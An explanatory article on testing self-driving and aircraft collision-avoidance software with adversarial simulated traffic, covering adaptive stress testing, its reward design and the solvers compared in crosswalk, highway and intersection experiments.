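# Adversarial traffic agents trained by reinforcement learning to test driving policies

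## Testing a driving policy with traffic that tries to make it crash

Adversarial traffic testing uses a simulator to find faults in self-driving software. The tested policy is the program that drives one simulated car, called the ego vehicle. A second program, the adversary, controls some of the other cars or pedestrians and receives a numerical reward that depends on whether the ego vehicle crashes. A learning algorithm adjusts the adversary over thousands or millions of simulated runs to increase its reward, while the tested policy stays fixed. This produces a set of crashes that engineers can replay and study or, with a different reward, an estimate of how often the ego vehicle would crash in normal traffic. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and reward. Some of it uses tree search, which tries out branching sequences of moves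 from a fixed starting point.

### Why ordinary driving is a poor test

Average drivers in the United States crash about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ times per mile, or once in roughly 530,000 miles, according to *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). This figure matches reported crashes only. A RAND Corporation chart, reproduced in the trade-press article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, shows 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated total of 382, so the true rate is probably about twice as high, which is still very low.

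The chart illustrates *Driving to Safety*, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate its reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They found that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive. For example, a fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is 20 per cent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars about 225 years, driving round the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour.

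Simulation makes the miles cheap and harmless but leaves the odds as they were. Feng and colleagues simulated a car on a two-lane highway, 400 m at a time, among background vehicles that followed a naturalistic model, that is, a probability model of ordinary driving fitted to recorded traffic. The car crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of the runs, which works out at some 37 crashes in about 234 million runs. The usual sampling formula shows why this is so expensive. To know a small crash rate p to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence, a tester needs about

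N ≈ (1.645 / 0.3)² / p ≈ 30 / p

runs, or in other words has to wait for about thirty crashes. At the rate above that means 190 million runs, the same number that Feng and colleagues give. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, gave the problem its name: the events of interest are so rare that most of the available data contain little information about them.

An adversary makes dangerous encounters common. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) hold in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that an automated driving system should tolerate some misbehaviour by others, and that failing to survive tolerable misbehaviour is a deficiency of the system. They concede that nobody has a complete way to distinguish tolerable misbehaviour from the rest, so one could still object that a car that copes with normal traffic should not be held responsible for a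 hostile pedestrian's conduct.

### The testing loop

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a minimal example of the method. A car is 35 m from a crosswalk and travelling at 11.20 m/s. A pedestrian starts 2 m away and walks at 1 m/s. If the car does not brake, it reaches the crosswalk in just over three seconds. The pedestrian covers about three metres in that time, so a slight change in the pedestrian's pace or direction determines whether they collide.

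Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran several versions of this scene. A single run goes as follows.

1. The simulator puts the car and the pedestrian in their starting positions.
2. The adversary chooses the pedestrian's acceleration, along the road and across it, for the next time step. In these experiments it also chooses the errors in the car's sensor readings, so the search covers faulty hardware as well as awkward walking.
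3. The simulator moves the pedestrian. The car's sensors take their readings, a filter smooths them, and the tested policy converts the result into acceleration or braking, which moves the car.
4. A check compares the new situation with the failure event, the set of simulator states that count as failure. Here that is any collision between car and pedestrian.
5. A reward function turns the outcome into a number and returns it to the adversary. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until there is a collision or time runs out, and then a new run begins.

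The failure event has to be something a computer can check at every step, such as a collision, rather than a departure from "correct driving". *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light, with no further consequences, to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. Whether that was correct depends on how much the manoeuvre endangered other people and on what the specification forbids. The paper therefore uses a continuous measure of safety and counts a run as a failure if the measure falls below a threshold. A common measure in driving is the miss distance, the gap between two road users at their closest approach.

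In the crosswalk scene, the tested policy is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple car-following rule that researchers often use in this role. The rule keeps the car at a desired speed on an empty road and at a safe distance behind another vehicle, based on their relative speed. Koren and colleagues set the desired speed at 25 miles per hour and made the rule treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Someone crossing hardly moves along the road, so the car stops. The modified rule does not respond to anyone still on the kerb. Koren and colleagues wanted a policy with a weakness to find, and they state that this one is not a safe model.

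Later experiments use fuller simulators instead of the crosswalk. SUMO is a microscopic traffic simulator, meaning it computes each vehicle's motion separately. MetaDrive is a lightweight driving simulator for reinforcement learning that can assemble road layouts automatically or rebuild them from recorded traffic. CARLA renders three-dimensional towns and simulates camera and laser-sensor data, so it can test perception software as well as driving decisions.

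### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the description of the scene that the adversary uses to choose an action. For a scene with one pedestrian, Koren and colleagues use four numbers, which give the relative position and velocity of the pedestrian and the car, each in two directions. The *action* is what the adversary chooses at each time step. In their case it consists of six numbers, two for acceleration and four for sensor error. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The tested policy drives the car and the adversary's policy moves the pedestrian, but only the adversary's policy learns. The *reward* is a number the adversary receives after each step, and its goal is to maximize the expected sum of rewards over a run. A discount factor between 0 and 1 can reduce the weight of later rewards.

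Together these make up a *Markov decision process*: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For the adversary, the ego vehicle is part of the transition rule. The tested policy does not change during training, so the way it brakes is a fixed part of the environment, like the friction of the road. A different tested policy would give the adversary a different decision process to solve.

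Many adversaries learn by *policy gradient*. The policy is a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and it gives out probabilities π(a | s; θ) from which the program draws actions at random, so that no two runs are quite alike. After N runs, with total reward Rᵢ in run i, the basic estimate of how to change the weights is

gradient ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ),

where the inner sum goes over the time steps of run i. The effect is that actions from well-rewarded runs become more probable. If pedestrians who drifted a little towards the car scored better than those who walked straight, the next batch will drift more. The formula also shows where rarity does its damage. Suppose the reward is positive for a crash and zero otherwise. A batch without a crash then gives an estimate of exactly zero, and the adversary learns nothing from it. If one run in a million crashes, the estimate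 swings wildly from batch to batch. Koren and colleagues eased this by making the penalty for a run without a crash grow with the final distance between pedestrian and car, so that even a miss carried some information.

*Black-box access* means that the adversary can feed inputs to the tested policy and observe what happens, but knows nothing of its internal workings. White-box methods such as formal verification use the system's design and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that such proofs are feasible for small neural networks but generally not for networks with millions of weights. Black-box testing is therefore often the only option for large systems, but a search that finds no crash does not prove that none is possible. Access to the simulator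 can be limited too. In the crosswalk experiments, the reinforcement learner read positions and velocities from the simulator, while the tree search read no state and identified each situation by the list of its own earlier choices. This works because those choices fix every random element in the simulation, so replaying them leads to the same situation.

The five steps above describe *closed-loop* testing, in which the tested policy's commands move the ego vehicle, so a mistake changes what it meets next. In *open-loop* testing, the policy receives a recording, such as one of a human driver approaching the crosswalk, and testers compare its planned braking with the driver's. The plan never moves the car, so a policy that would brake a second too late gets a worse score but causes no collision, and the pedestrian has nothing to react to. An intermediate method lets the policy move the ego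 vehicle while everyone else repeats a recorded path, so the pedestrian keeps walking even into the side of a stopped car. Testing with an adversary that responds to the ego vehicle requires a simulation in which each can react to the other.

### Three aims that need three rewards

Each study in this field has one of three aims, and its results are easy to misread if the reader doesn't know which. Here x is the complete sequence of the adversary's actions in one run, and p(x) is the probability of that sequence in ordinary traffic. The definitions below follow Corso and colleagues.

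*Falsification* looks for any x that ends in the failure event. The reward can simply be points for a crash. In one demonstration, Feng and colleagues let an adversary control the eight background vehicles nearest to the ego vehicle and gave it a reward of 20 for a crash and 0 for anything else. The reward can also increase as the miss distance shrinks. Neither reward includes p(x), so a crash with a pedestrian who sprints into the front of the car scores as well as a crash with one who steps out from a spot where a careful driver should have looked.

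*Most-likely failure analysis* searches for the failing x with the largest p(x). The reward therefore penalises each action more the less probable it is under the naturalistic model, and it penalises a run that ends without a failure more than any plausible amount of improbable behaviour. Adaptive stress testing is a search of this form. In the crosswalk scene, the naturalistic model is a hand-chosen bell curve centred on zero acceleration, so the adversary receives no penalty if the pedestrian holds course and a large one if the pedestrian swerves.

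Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer say that finding the most likely failure is useful because it points engineers to a fault and because its probability is an upper bound on that of every other failure. The bound applies to each failure separately, not to their combined probability. Suppose the most likely fatal path across the road has a probability of one in a million, and a thousand other fatal paths have a probability of one in two million each. The total is then about one in two thousand, roughly 500 times the probability of the most likely path.

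*Failure probability estimation* looks for that total, the share of runs in ordinary traffic that would end in failure. The adversary draws its sequences from a distribution q(x) under which crashes are frequent, and the tester corrects for this afterwards:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · 1[xᵢ fails],

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. If pedestrians dart out a thousand times more often in the test than in life, each crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction is valid only if q leaves no possible failure with zero probability, and the estimate is erratic if q makes some common failure too rare, because one such run then enters the average with an enormous weight.

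Feng and colleagues give the adversary a reward of zero for a run without a crash and, for a run with one, minus the product of two importance weights. One weight is calculated for the adversary in training, the other for a separate policy that collects the runs and never changes. Since the collecting policy determines which crashes occur, the adversary cannot raise its reward by avoiding them. It can do so only by lowering the weights, which means giving more probability to the crashes that ordinary traffic produces most often. This reduces the variance of the estimated crash rate. In the two-lane highway test, the resulting traffic caused a crash in 3.21 × 10⁻³ of the runs, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic, so the raw collision rate would overstate the risk by that factor. After weighting, the estimate matched the rate in ordinary traffic to within the precision of the experiment,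 and the adversarial test needed roughly two thousand times fewer runs.

Estimation is the most informative of these aims. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that it also achieves the other two, because estimating the probability of failure uncovers failures, and the most likely can then be picked from them. Falsification tends to settle on a single failure and leave the rest unexplored, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) attributes the same drawback to adaptive stress testing. But falsification has the advantage of not needing p(x), while the other two aims inherit every error in the naturalistic model. Liu and Feng warn that when dangerous behaviour has a probability of around one in a million, even a small absolute error in the model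 can invalidate the results.

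## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely crash

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) to examine a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision warning system that airliners carry. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and, when two are on course to meet, instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off. The failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers cannot eliminate this risk, because pilots take time to respond, sensors are noisy, and a system that warned early enough to prevent every conflict would give too many needless alerts, so they wanted to know what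 the remaining failures look like.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a search for just any failure would succeed too easily, because an oncoming car can swerve across the centre line too late for any driving policy to avoid it.

### From probabilities to a reward

The solver chooses a sequence of disturbances, which are the random elements of the scene, such as a pilot's next manoeuvre. Among all sequences that end in the failure event, it looks for the one with the largest product of probabilities. Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum, not a product, so Lee and colleagues used logarithms. In the 2015 version the reward is

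- 0 when the run reaches the failure event,
- −∞ when the run ends without one,
- log P at every other step, where P is the probability of what happened in that step.

A run that fails therefore scores the logarithm of its probability. For example, if a failing run has three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.69, −2.30 and −0.69. They add up to −3.69, which is the logarithm of 0.025, the product of the three probabilities.

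The infinite penalty is correct in theory but doesn't guide the search. A run in which the aircraft miss each other by 600 feet scores the same as one in which they miss by ten miles, so the search is little better than random sampling until it finds a failure. Lee and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with a large finite one that increases with the miss distance.

Adaptive stress testing can also search for failures other than collisions. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applies it to the software that predicts an aircraft's path, with a reward for the trajectory as a whole.

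### Random seeds in place of a hidden state

The ACAS X prototype came as a compiled program with internal memory that the testers could neither read nor set. This is a problem for tree search, which has to return to earlier situations to try different continuations. Lee and colleagues worked around this problem with a three-function interface.

- *Initialize* puts the simulator back in its starting state.
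- *Step* takes the solver's choice, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the probability of what happened and whether the failure event occurred.
- *IsTerminal* returns true if the run has ended.

At each step, the solver chooses a random seed, which is the starting value for the formula a computer uses to produce random numbers. The seed fixes every number that follows, and the simulator uses those numbers to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres from the naturalistic model. The same seeds in the same order, from the same starting state, always give the same run. For example, to return to the situation reached with seeds 17, 402 and 88, the solver calls Initialize and then calls Step once with each seed, in that order. The list [17, 402, 88] can therefore represent the situation, even though the solver has no access to the aircraft's positions.

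Consecutive seeds, such as 402 and 403, produce manoeuvres no more alike than those from any other two seeds, so the solver cannot refine a promising manoeuvre by changing its seed slightly. If a simulator exposes its random variables, the solver can choose their values directly. AdaStress, an open-source package for adaptive stress testing, supports both approaches, and its documentation on JuliaHub calls the direct one a gray-box simulation.

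### What the search found in the air

Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US airspace built on radar data. With 2,000 iterations per encounter, the solver found near mid-air collisions in 18 of them. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found them in 25 of 100 encounters. Random sampling found none in two-aircraft encounters at any of the computing times they tried. Where the solver found none, it is unclear whether the search was too short or whether a near mid-air collision was impossible from that starting position.

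Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond to an instruction, so the aircraft told to climb began its climb from below the other. The probability density of this run was 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Densities are useful only for ranking comparable runs and are not probabilities. The most important finding by that measure involved three aircraft. Each received conflicting messages from the other two, all three followed the same vertical rate, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The density of this run was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ for another three-aircraft encounter, in which one aircraft had to avoid a second above it and a third below. The development team already knew of the fault, which is some evidence that the search finds real faults.

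An error in the naturalistic model made some failures in this ranking look more likely than they are. In these failures, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it. ACAS X issues traffic alerts well before its first instruction, and a pilot who has had an alert is less likely to do this, but the simulated pilots did not react to alerts.

Lee and colleagues (2018) also used the method to compare two systems. They ran ACAS X and TCAS in parallel simulators with the same seeds, rewarding the solver for a failure in one simulator and penalizing it for a failure in the other. They searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each encounter, or 27,000 runs per direction. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 starting positions, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting positions. This agrees with other studies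 that found ACAS X safer, but the counts come from a search for failures and do not show how often either system would fail in service. The same comparison could show whether a new version of a driving policy has faults that the old one lacked.

### The reward at the crosswalk

Koren and colleagues brought the method to cars, in work they presented at a conference in 2018. Their reward for the crosswalk scene has the same three cases:

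- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian,
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance if time runs out, where distance is the gap in metres between the car and the closest pedestrian,
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the solver's action was.

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which generalizes the idea of "so many standard deviations from the mean" to several quantities at once. If the quantities are independent, as they are here,

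M = √( Σᵢ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² ),

where aᵢ is one component of the action, μᵢ its expected value and σᵢ its standard deviation. The six components of a pedestrian's action, two for acceleration and four for sensor error, all have an expected value of zero. A pedestrian who holds course in front of perfect sensors has M = 0 and pays −log 1 = 0. If a single component is two standard deviations from zero, M is 2 and the reward is −log 3, or about −1.1.

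Suppose time runs out with the pedestrian 3 m from the car. The last step scores −10,000 − 3,000 = −13,000. If the gap is 1 m, it scores −11,000, so the solver is rewarded for closing the gap. A run that ends in a collision scores about −2.2 in total if two steps have M = 2 and behaviour is otherwise as expected. Even a hundred steps with M = 1,000 would subtract only about 690, so a collision reached through very odd behaviour would still score far higher than a run without one, which loses at least 10,000.

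In the crosswalk test, the distance term uses the gap between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run, whereas the aircraft work used the gap at the closest approach. A car that passes half a metre from the pedestrian and is 40 m down the road when time runs out scores −50,000, much worse than a car that stopped 3 m short. The term therefore pushes the search towards pedestrians who end up near the car, who are not always the ones who were nearly hit.

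The term −log(1 + M) is also only a stand-in for the log probability. For a bell curve, the true log density falls with M²/2. Suppose one run has a single violent action, M = 8, another has eight mild ones, M = 1 each, and all other actions in both runs are the expected ones. The crosswalk reward penalises the violent run by 2.2 and the mild run by 5.5, so the violent run scores higher. Under the bell curve the penalties are 32 and 4, which makes the mild run e²⁸ times as likely. Because the reward favours a few sharp deviations over many small ones, the crash that the solver returns as the most likely may not be the most likely under the testers' model.

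Koren and colleagues state the method in general form, with a penalty of −α − βf(s) for a run without a failure and a reward of −g(a) − ηh(s) for an ordinary step. The function g measures how improbable the action is, and f and h are optional hints. A tester can use the hints to add other terms, such as the car's share of the blame or how much a crash differs from earlier ones.

### Monte Carlo tree search

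Monte Carlo tree search was the first solver used in both the aircraft and crosswalk studies. It builds a tree whose nodes are situations and whose branches are choices, in this case seeds. Each iteration simulates a run in three stages.

1. *Search.* From the starting situation, the solver follows branches that are already in the tree. At each node it takes the branch with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the average total reward that followed choice a in situation s, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, and N(s, a) is the number of times the solver made that choice there.
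2. *Expansion.* When the solver reaches a situation that is not in the tree, it adds a node for it.
3. *Rollout.* From there it picks seeds at random until the run ends. The total reward then updates Q for every branch on the path.

The square root is a bonus for choices that the solver has rarely tried, and the constant c, which was 100 in the aircraft experiments, sets its size. For example, a node with 100 visits might have one seed that the solver has tried 60 times, with an average reward of −1,500, and another that it has tried 5 times, with an average of −1,560. Adding bonuses of about 28 and 96 gives scores of −1,472 and −1,464, so the solver picks the second seed despite its worse average. If that seed keeps giving low rewards, its bonus shrinks and the solver stops picking it.

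With billions of possible seeds, a solver that always chose an untried one would never try any seed twice, and its averages would be meaningless. *Progressive widening* prevents this by letting the solver add a new seed at a node only while the number of seeds there is below k N(s)^α. With the values from the aircraft work, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000, an average of about six visits per seed by then. Lee and colleagues started from *double* progressive widening, which also puts a limit of the same form on the number of different outcomes that can follow one choice. They switched this limit off because a seed has only one possible outcome.

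The best run may well occur during a rollout, and the tree does not store individual rollouts. The 2018 version of the aircraft solver therefore stores the best sequence of seeds separately, and engineers can replay it to reproduce the failure.

### The deep reinforcement learning solver

Koren and colleagues added a second solver, a neural network trained by policy gradient. The network takes the state as input and outputs a mean for each component of the action. The program then samples the action from a normal distribution around these means. The widths of the distribution are learned separately and are the same in every state.

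The update differs from the basic policy gradient in two ways. It replaces the total reward of a run with the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the total reward that the current policy can expect from situation s. If the expected total is −12,500 and a step towards the car raises it to −11,900, the advantage of that step is +600. Both totals are terrible, but the comparison shows which way to go. Secondly, the solver limits the size of each update. The method, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), looks for new weights that maximize the average of

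[π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)] · A(s, a)

on condition that the new policy's probabilities stay close to the old ones. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Without such a limit, one lucky batch of runs could push the policy somewhere it cannot recover from.

Koren and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for this solver. Lee and colleagues used no discount, so that the sum of rewards would match the log probability of the run exactly. With the discount, an improbable action late in the run reduces the total reward less than the same action at the start.

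### What the crosswalk experiment showed

Koren and colleagues tested both solvers on three versions of the scene. In the first, one pedestrian starts 2 m from the centre of the car's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 m away. In the third, there are two pedestrians, one 2 m away and the other 5 m away on the opposite side. The table gives the number of calls to Step and the total reward of the crash each solver found. A reward closer to zero means a more likely crash.

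| Starting positions | Tree search: calls | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Deep RL: calls | Deep RL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 4.91 × 10⁸ | −131 | −71 | 8 × 10⁵ | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 × 10⁶ | −38 | −15 | 8 × 10⁵ | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, 2 m and 5 m | 1.61 × 10⁹ | −161 | −104 | 1 × 10⁶ | −52 |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needs less than 1 per cent of the calls that tree search needs. This holds for the pedestrian at 2 m (0.16 per cent) and the two pedestrians (0.06 per cent), but not for the pedestrian at 4 m (43 per cent). The 4 m version is easy because the pedestrian only has to keep walking, covering about 4.4 m by the time the car arrives, to end up in front of it.

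The tree-search counts also need a correction, because each is the average number of calls before the first collision, over 100 separate searches, multiplied by 100. Koren and colleagues multiplied to represent the calls needed for confidence in the result, but they describe no such adjustment for the reinforcement learner. A single tree search took an average of about 4.9 million calls for the pedestrian at 2 m, 18,500 for the pedestrian at 4 m and 16 million for the two pedestrians. The learner needed about a sixth as many calls in the first case, 43 times as many in the second and a sixteenth as many in the third. The comparison is still uneven, because the tree-search count stops at the first collision while the learner's count is for a converged policy. The learner also had access to positions and velocities, which tree search did not. If the aim is simply to find a crash, the experiment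 supports a moderate advantage for the learner in the harder scenes and none in the easy one.

The learner has a clearer advantage in the quality of the crashes it finds. Its crash had a better reward in all three versions, even if the sensor noise in the tree-search runs is counted as zero, as in the middle column. Noise accounts for between half and seven eighths of the gap. The tree-search runs always contain some noise because each seed produces all six numbers at random. If the numbers come from the naturalistic model, as they did in the aircraft work, a typical draw has an M of about 2.4 and lowers the reward by about 1.2 per step, or about 60 over fifty steps, even though nothing unusual has happened. The neural network can set the average noise to zero and narrow the distribution around it.

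Tree search had the pedestrian at 2 m almost stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the learner found a smoother path with less acceleration. With two pedestrians, one seed determines the movements of both, so tree search could not keep a good movement for one while changing the other's. The pedestrian who was not going to be hit suddenly dashed toward the far side of the road, which increased the penalty without helping to cause the crash.

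Although both solvers found collisions by exploiting the rule that the car ignores people on the kerb, Koren and colleagues blame the car only for the collision with the pedestrian at 4 m. Their failure event includes every collision, whoever caused it. They did not compare either solver with random sampling. Tree search needed 18,500 calls to find the collision with the pedestrian at 4 m, which is a few hundred runs of at most 100 steps each, so collisions were not rare in that scene.

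### Searching without a distance hint

The distance term guides the solver toward failures, but not every system has an obvious equivalent. Without it, the solver is rewarded during a run only for choosing probable actions. This leads it away from failures, because a good driving policy does not crash when everyone behaves as expected. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) addresses this case with Go-Explore, a solver from research on video games. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player has to complete several tasks in the right order before scoring any points.

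Go-Explore keeps a pool of cells, each of which stores a way of reaching some point in a run. It picks a cell, repeats the stored actions to get back to that point, and explores at random from there. When it reaches a new cell, it adds it to the pool, and when it finds a better or shorter way to an old one, it replaces the stored route. The original algorithm identifies a cell by a simplified description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to keep the simulator a black box, so they use the time step number and a rounded version of the latest action instead. This is crude, because a pedestrian in the middle of the road and one still on the kerb fall into the same cell if they make a similar movement at the same step, and the pool keeps only one of them.

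The probability of picking a cell is proportional to

v · (1 + Σ [w / √(n + 0.001) + 0.00001]),

where v is an estimate of the value of continuing from the cell, n counts how often the solver has used it in some way, and w is a weight. The weight is 0.3 for the number of times the solver has seen the cell and 0.1 for the number of times it has started from it. A cell that the solver has seen once gets a bonus of about 0.3 for novelty, and one that it has seen a hundred times gets 0.03.

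Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with tree search and a deep reinforcement learner that used a recurrent network. The network carries information from one step to the next, so the learner does not need the simulator's state. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500.

| Setting | Distance hint | Pedestrian starts | Steps | Solvers that found a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
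| Easy | yes | 4 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | all three |
| Medium | no | 6 m away | 50 of 0.1 s | tree search, Go-Explore |
| Hard | no | 6 m away | 100 of 0.05 s | Go-Explore |

In the easy setting, the reinforcement learner found the most likely crash and Go-Explore found the least likely. Tree search also beat Go-Explore in the medium setting. Every solver found more likely crashes after a further training phase, the backward algorithm, which starts from the last steps of a known crash and works towards the beginning. In the easy setting, this phase brought the reinforcement learner and tree search very close to the best possible reward of 0.

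The hard setting covers the same five seconds at the same crosswalk as the medium one, except that the solver makes twice as many decisions. That change alone made tree search fail, probably in part because random accelerations cancel out. With twice as many steps of half the length, the spread in the pedestrian's final speed is smaller by a factor of √2, so random exploration strays less far from the original path. Using shorter time steps in a simulation may therefore make crashes harder to find.

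Koren and Kochenderfer report no repeated trials, so chance may have affected these rankings. For collisions in most driving tests, the distance between the two road users is already known, so the easy setting applies. Go-Explore is more useful when testers can't measure how close a run came to failure.

### Tree search with several objectives

Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, returned to tree search with full traffic instead of a single crosswalk. They imported street maps of four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong into SUMO and filled them with random traffic. The solver steers and accelerates one vehicle, and all the others react to it using an extended version of the Intelligent Driver Model. A run counts as a failure if the controlled vehicle collides with another, so the tested policy is in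 effect SUMO's driver model.

The evaluation function has three parts: a reward for collisions, with a bonus for new kinds; a penalty for harsh acceleration, sharp turns and straying from the centre of the lane; and a penalty that depends on two standard measures of danger. These measures are the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed, and the deceleration a driver would need to avoid the collision. Li and colleagues place their work in the tradition of adaptive stress testing, but their function contains no probabilities. The solver looks for a crash with smooth and fairly restrained driving, which need not be the most likely crash, and the result gives no bound on the probability of other failures. The advantage is that testers don't need a probability model of the traffic.

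The solver also changes its selection rule during the search. It first adds the bonus for rarely tried choices, as usual, but subtracts it deep in the tree or once it has visited a node and all its children often enough. In the earlier example with two seeds, subtracting the bonus gives scores of about −1,528 for the seed with 60 trials and −1,656 for the one with 5, so the solver chooses the well-tested seed. This makes the solver less likely to pick its final crash because of a few lucky runs.

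The solver found a collision in 85 per cent of 2,000 runs, against 75.6 per cent for a version without the cost terms. There were no collisions when the controlled vehicle followed the ordinary driver model. Each run produced an average of 428 different collision trajectories, compared with 381 without the cost terms. The cost terms seem to have directed the search. With them, the solver mostly chose hard braking instead of spreading its choices almost evenly over dangerous manoeuvres.

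Changing the selection rule made the driving smoother. The penalty for acceleration and braking along the road fell from 107 to 52, and the penalty for sharp turns fell from 50 to 29. Li and colleagues also claim that their scenes are more complex than those of the baselines because the vehicles drove further and emitted more carbon dioxide. Their figures support only the claim about distance, which was 2 per cent greater than with the standard selection rule, while emissions were 11 per cent lower.

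## What the adversary controls: single road users or the whole scenario

The crosswalk adversary of Koren and colleagues chooses six numbers per pedestrian at every time step, or 600 over a run of 100 steps. Choosing actions step by step is *agent-level control*. A simpler adversary could use *scenario-level configuration*, deciding only how the run begins and then letting it play out. It might set where the pedestrian stands (two numbers), which way they face, and how close the car has to come before they set off. With ten settings for each number, these four numbers give 10,000 possible runs, few enough for a computer to try them all, compared with 10⁶⁰⁰ for the 600 numbers in the crosswalk example.

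These figures exaggerate the difference in search effort, because many of the 10⁶⁰⁰ sequences produce nearly the same walk and a learning algorithm doesn't have to try them all. In the crosswalk tests, the deep reinforcement learner used 8 × 10⁵ simulator steps for each scene with one pedestrian. This equals 8,000 full-length runs, about as many as the grid of starting values would need.

Setting the starting values would also have been enough to cause the crash with the pedestrian at 4 m, who only had to keep walking. But starting values alone cannot make a pedestrian stop when the car brakes and step forward again when it speeds up.

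### Learning where to put a cyclist

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Collide*, built a scenario-level adversary for an intersection in CARLA. The ego vehicle turns left or right and meets a cyclist. Before each run the adversary chooses four numbers:

- X and Y, the cyclist's starting position,
- Θ, the direction the cyclist faces,
- D, the trigger distance, which is how close the car has to come before the cyclist starts to move.

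It draws them one after another from a chain of conditional distributions,

P(X, Y, Θ, D | S) = P(X | S) · P(Y | S) · P(Θ | S, X, Y) · P(D | S, X, Y, Θ),

where S stands for the ego vehicle's route and target speed. The order of the chain is human knowledge built into the method. The direction that leads to a collision depends on where the cyclist starts, and the right moment to set off depends on both. Each link is a normal distribution, and a small neural network computes its mean and width from the values already drawn. The program then rescales the draw to the range of the quantity. For the direction, which has an average of 180° and a range of 360°, a draw of 0.25 becomes 180 + 0.25 × 360 = 270°.

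The reward is minus the distance between cyclist and car, plus 10 for a collision, minus 20 if the cyclist starts within 3 m of the car's route. A collision scores about 10 if the cyclist starts outside that 3 m zone and about −10 if the cyclist starts inside it. A miss by 5 m scores −5 if the cyclist starts outside the zone, so the adversary does better to miss by a few metres than to place the cyclist right in front of the car.

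Ding and colleagues train the chain with the basic policy gradient, which is also known as REINFORCE. Since the adversary makes only one decision per run, the sum over time steps shrinks to a single term, the log probability of the four numbers:

log P(X | S) + log P(Y | S) + log P(Θ | S, X, Y) + log P(D | S, X, Y, Θ).

If the best-scoring runs in a batch have the cyclist starting to the left of the junction and facing right, the update moves the mean of X to the left and makes "facing right" more probable for cyclists who start there. A small extra term rewards wide distributions, so the adversary doesn't settle on one starting point too early.

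Training took at most 1,600 runs (100 batches of 16), spread over ten routes and target speeds from 20 to 50 km/h. For comparison, Ding and colleagues ran a grid search that divided the same four ranges using the values 4, 3, 20 and 10. If these are step sizes, the grid has about 10,800 points. The grid search has to start again for every new route or speed, whereas the trained adversary adapts to them. On four routes not in its training set, it put the cyclist to the left of the intersection for left turns and to the right for right turns.

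Ding and colleagues note that these are blind spots that human drivers tend to overlook. However, the tested policy was a simple route follower with a PID controller, a standard device that continually corrects the gap between the planned and actual paths. They do not describe the policy responding to other road users. If it did not, the adversary only had to get its timing right, and the match with human blind spots is not evidence of how well the policy watches for cyclists.

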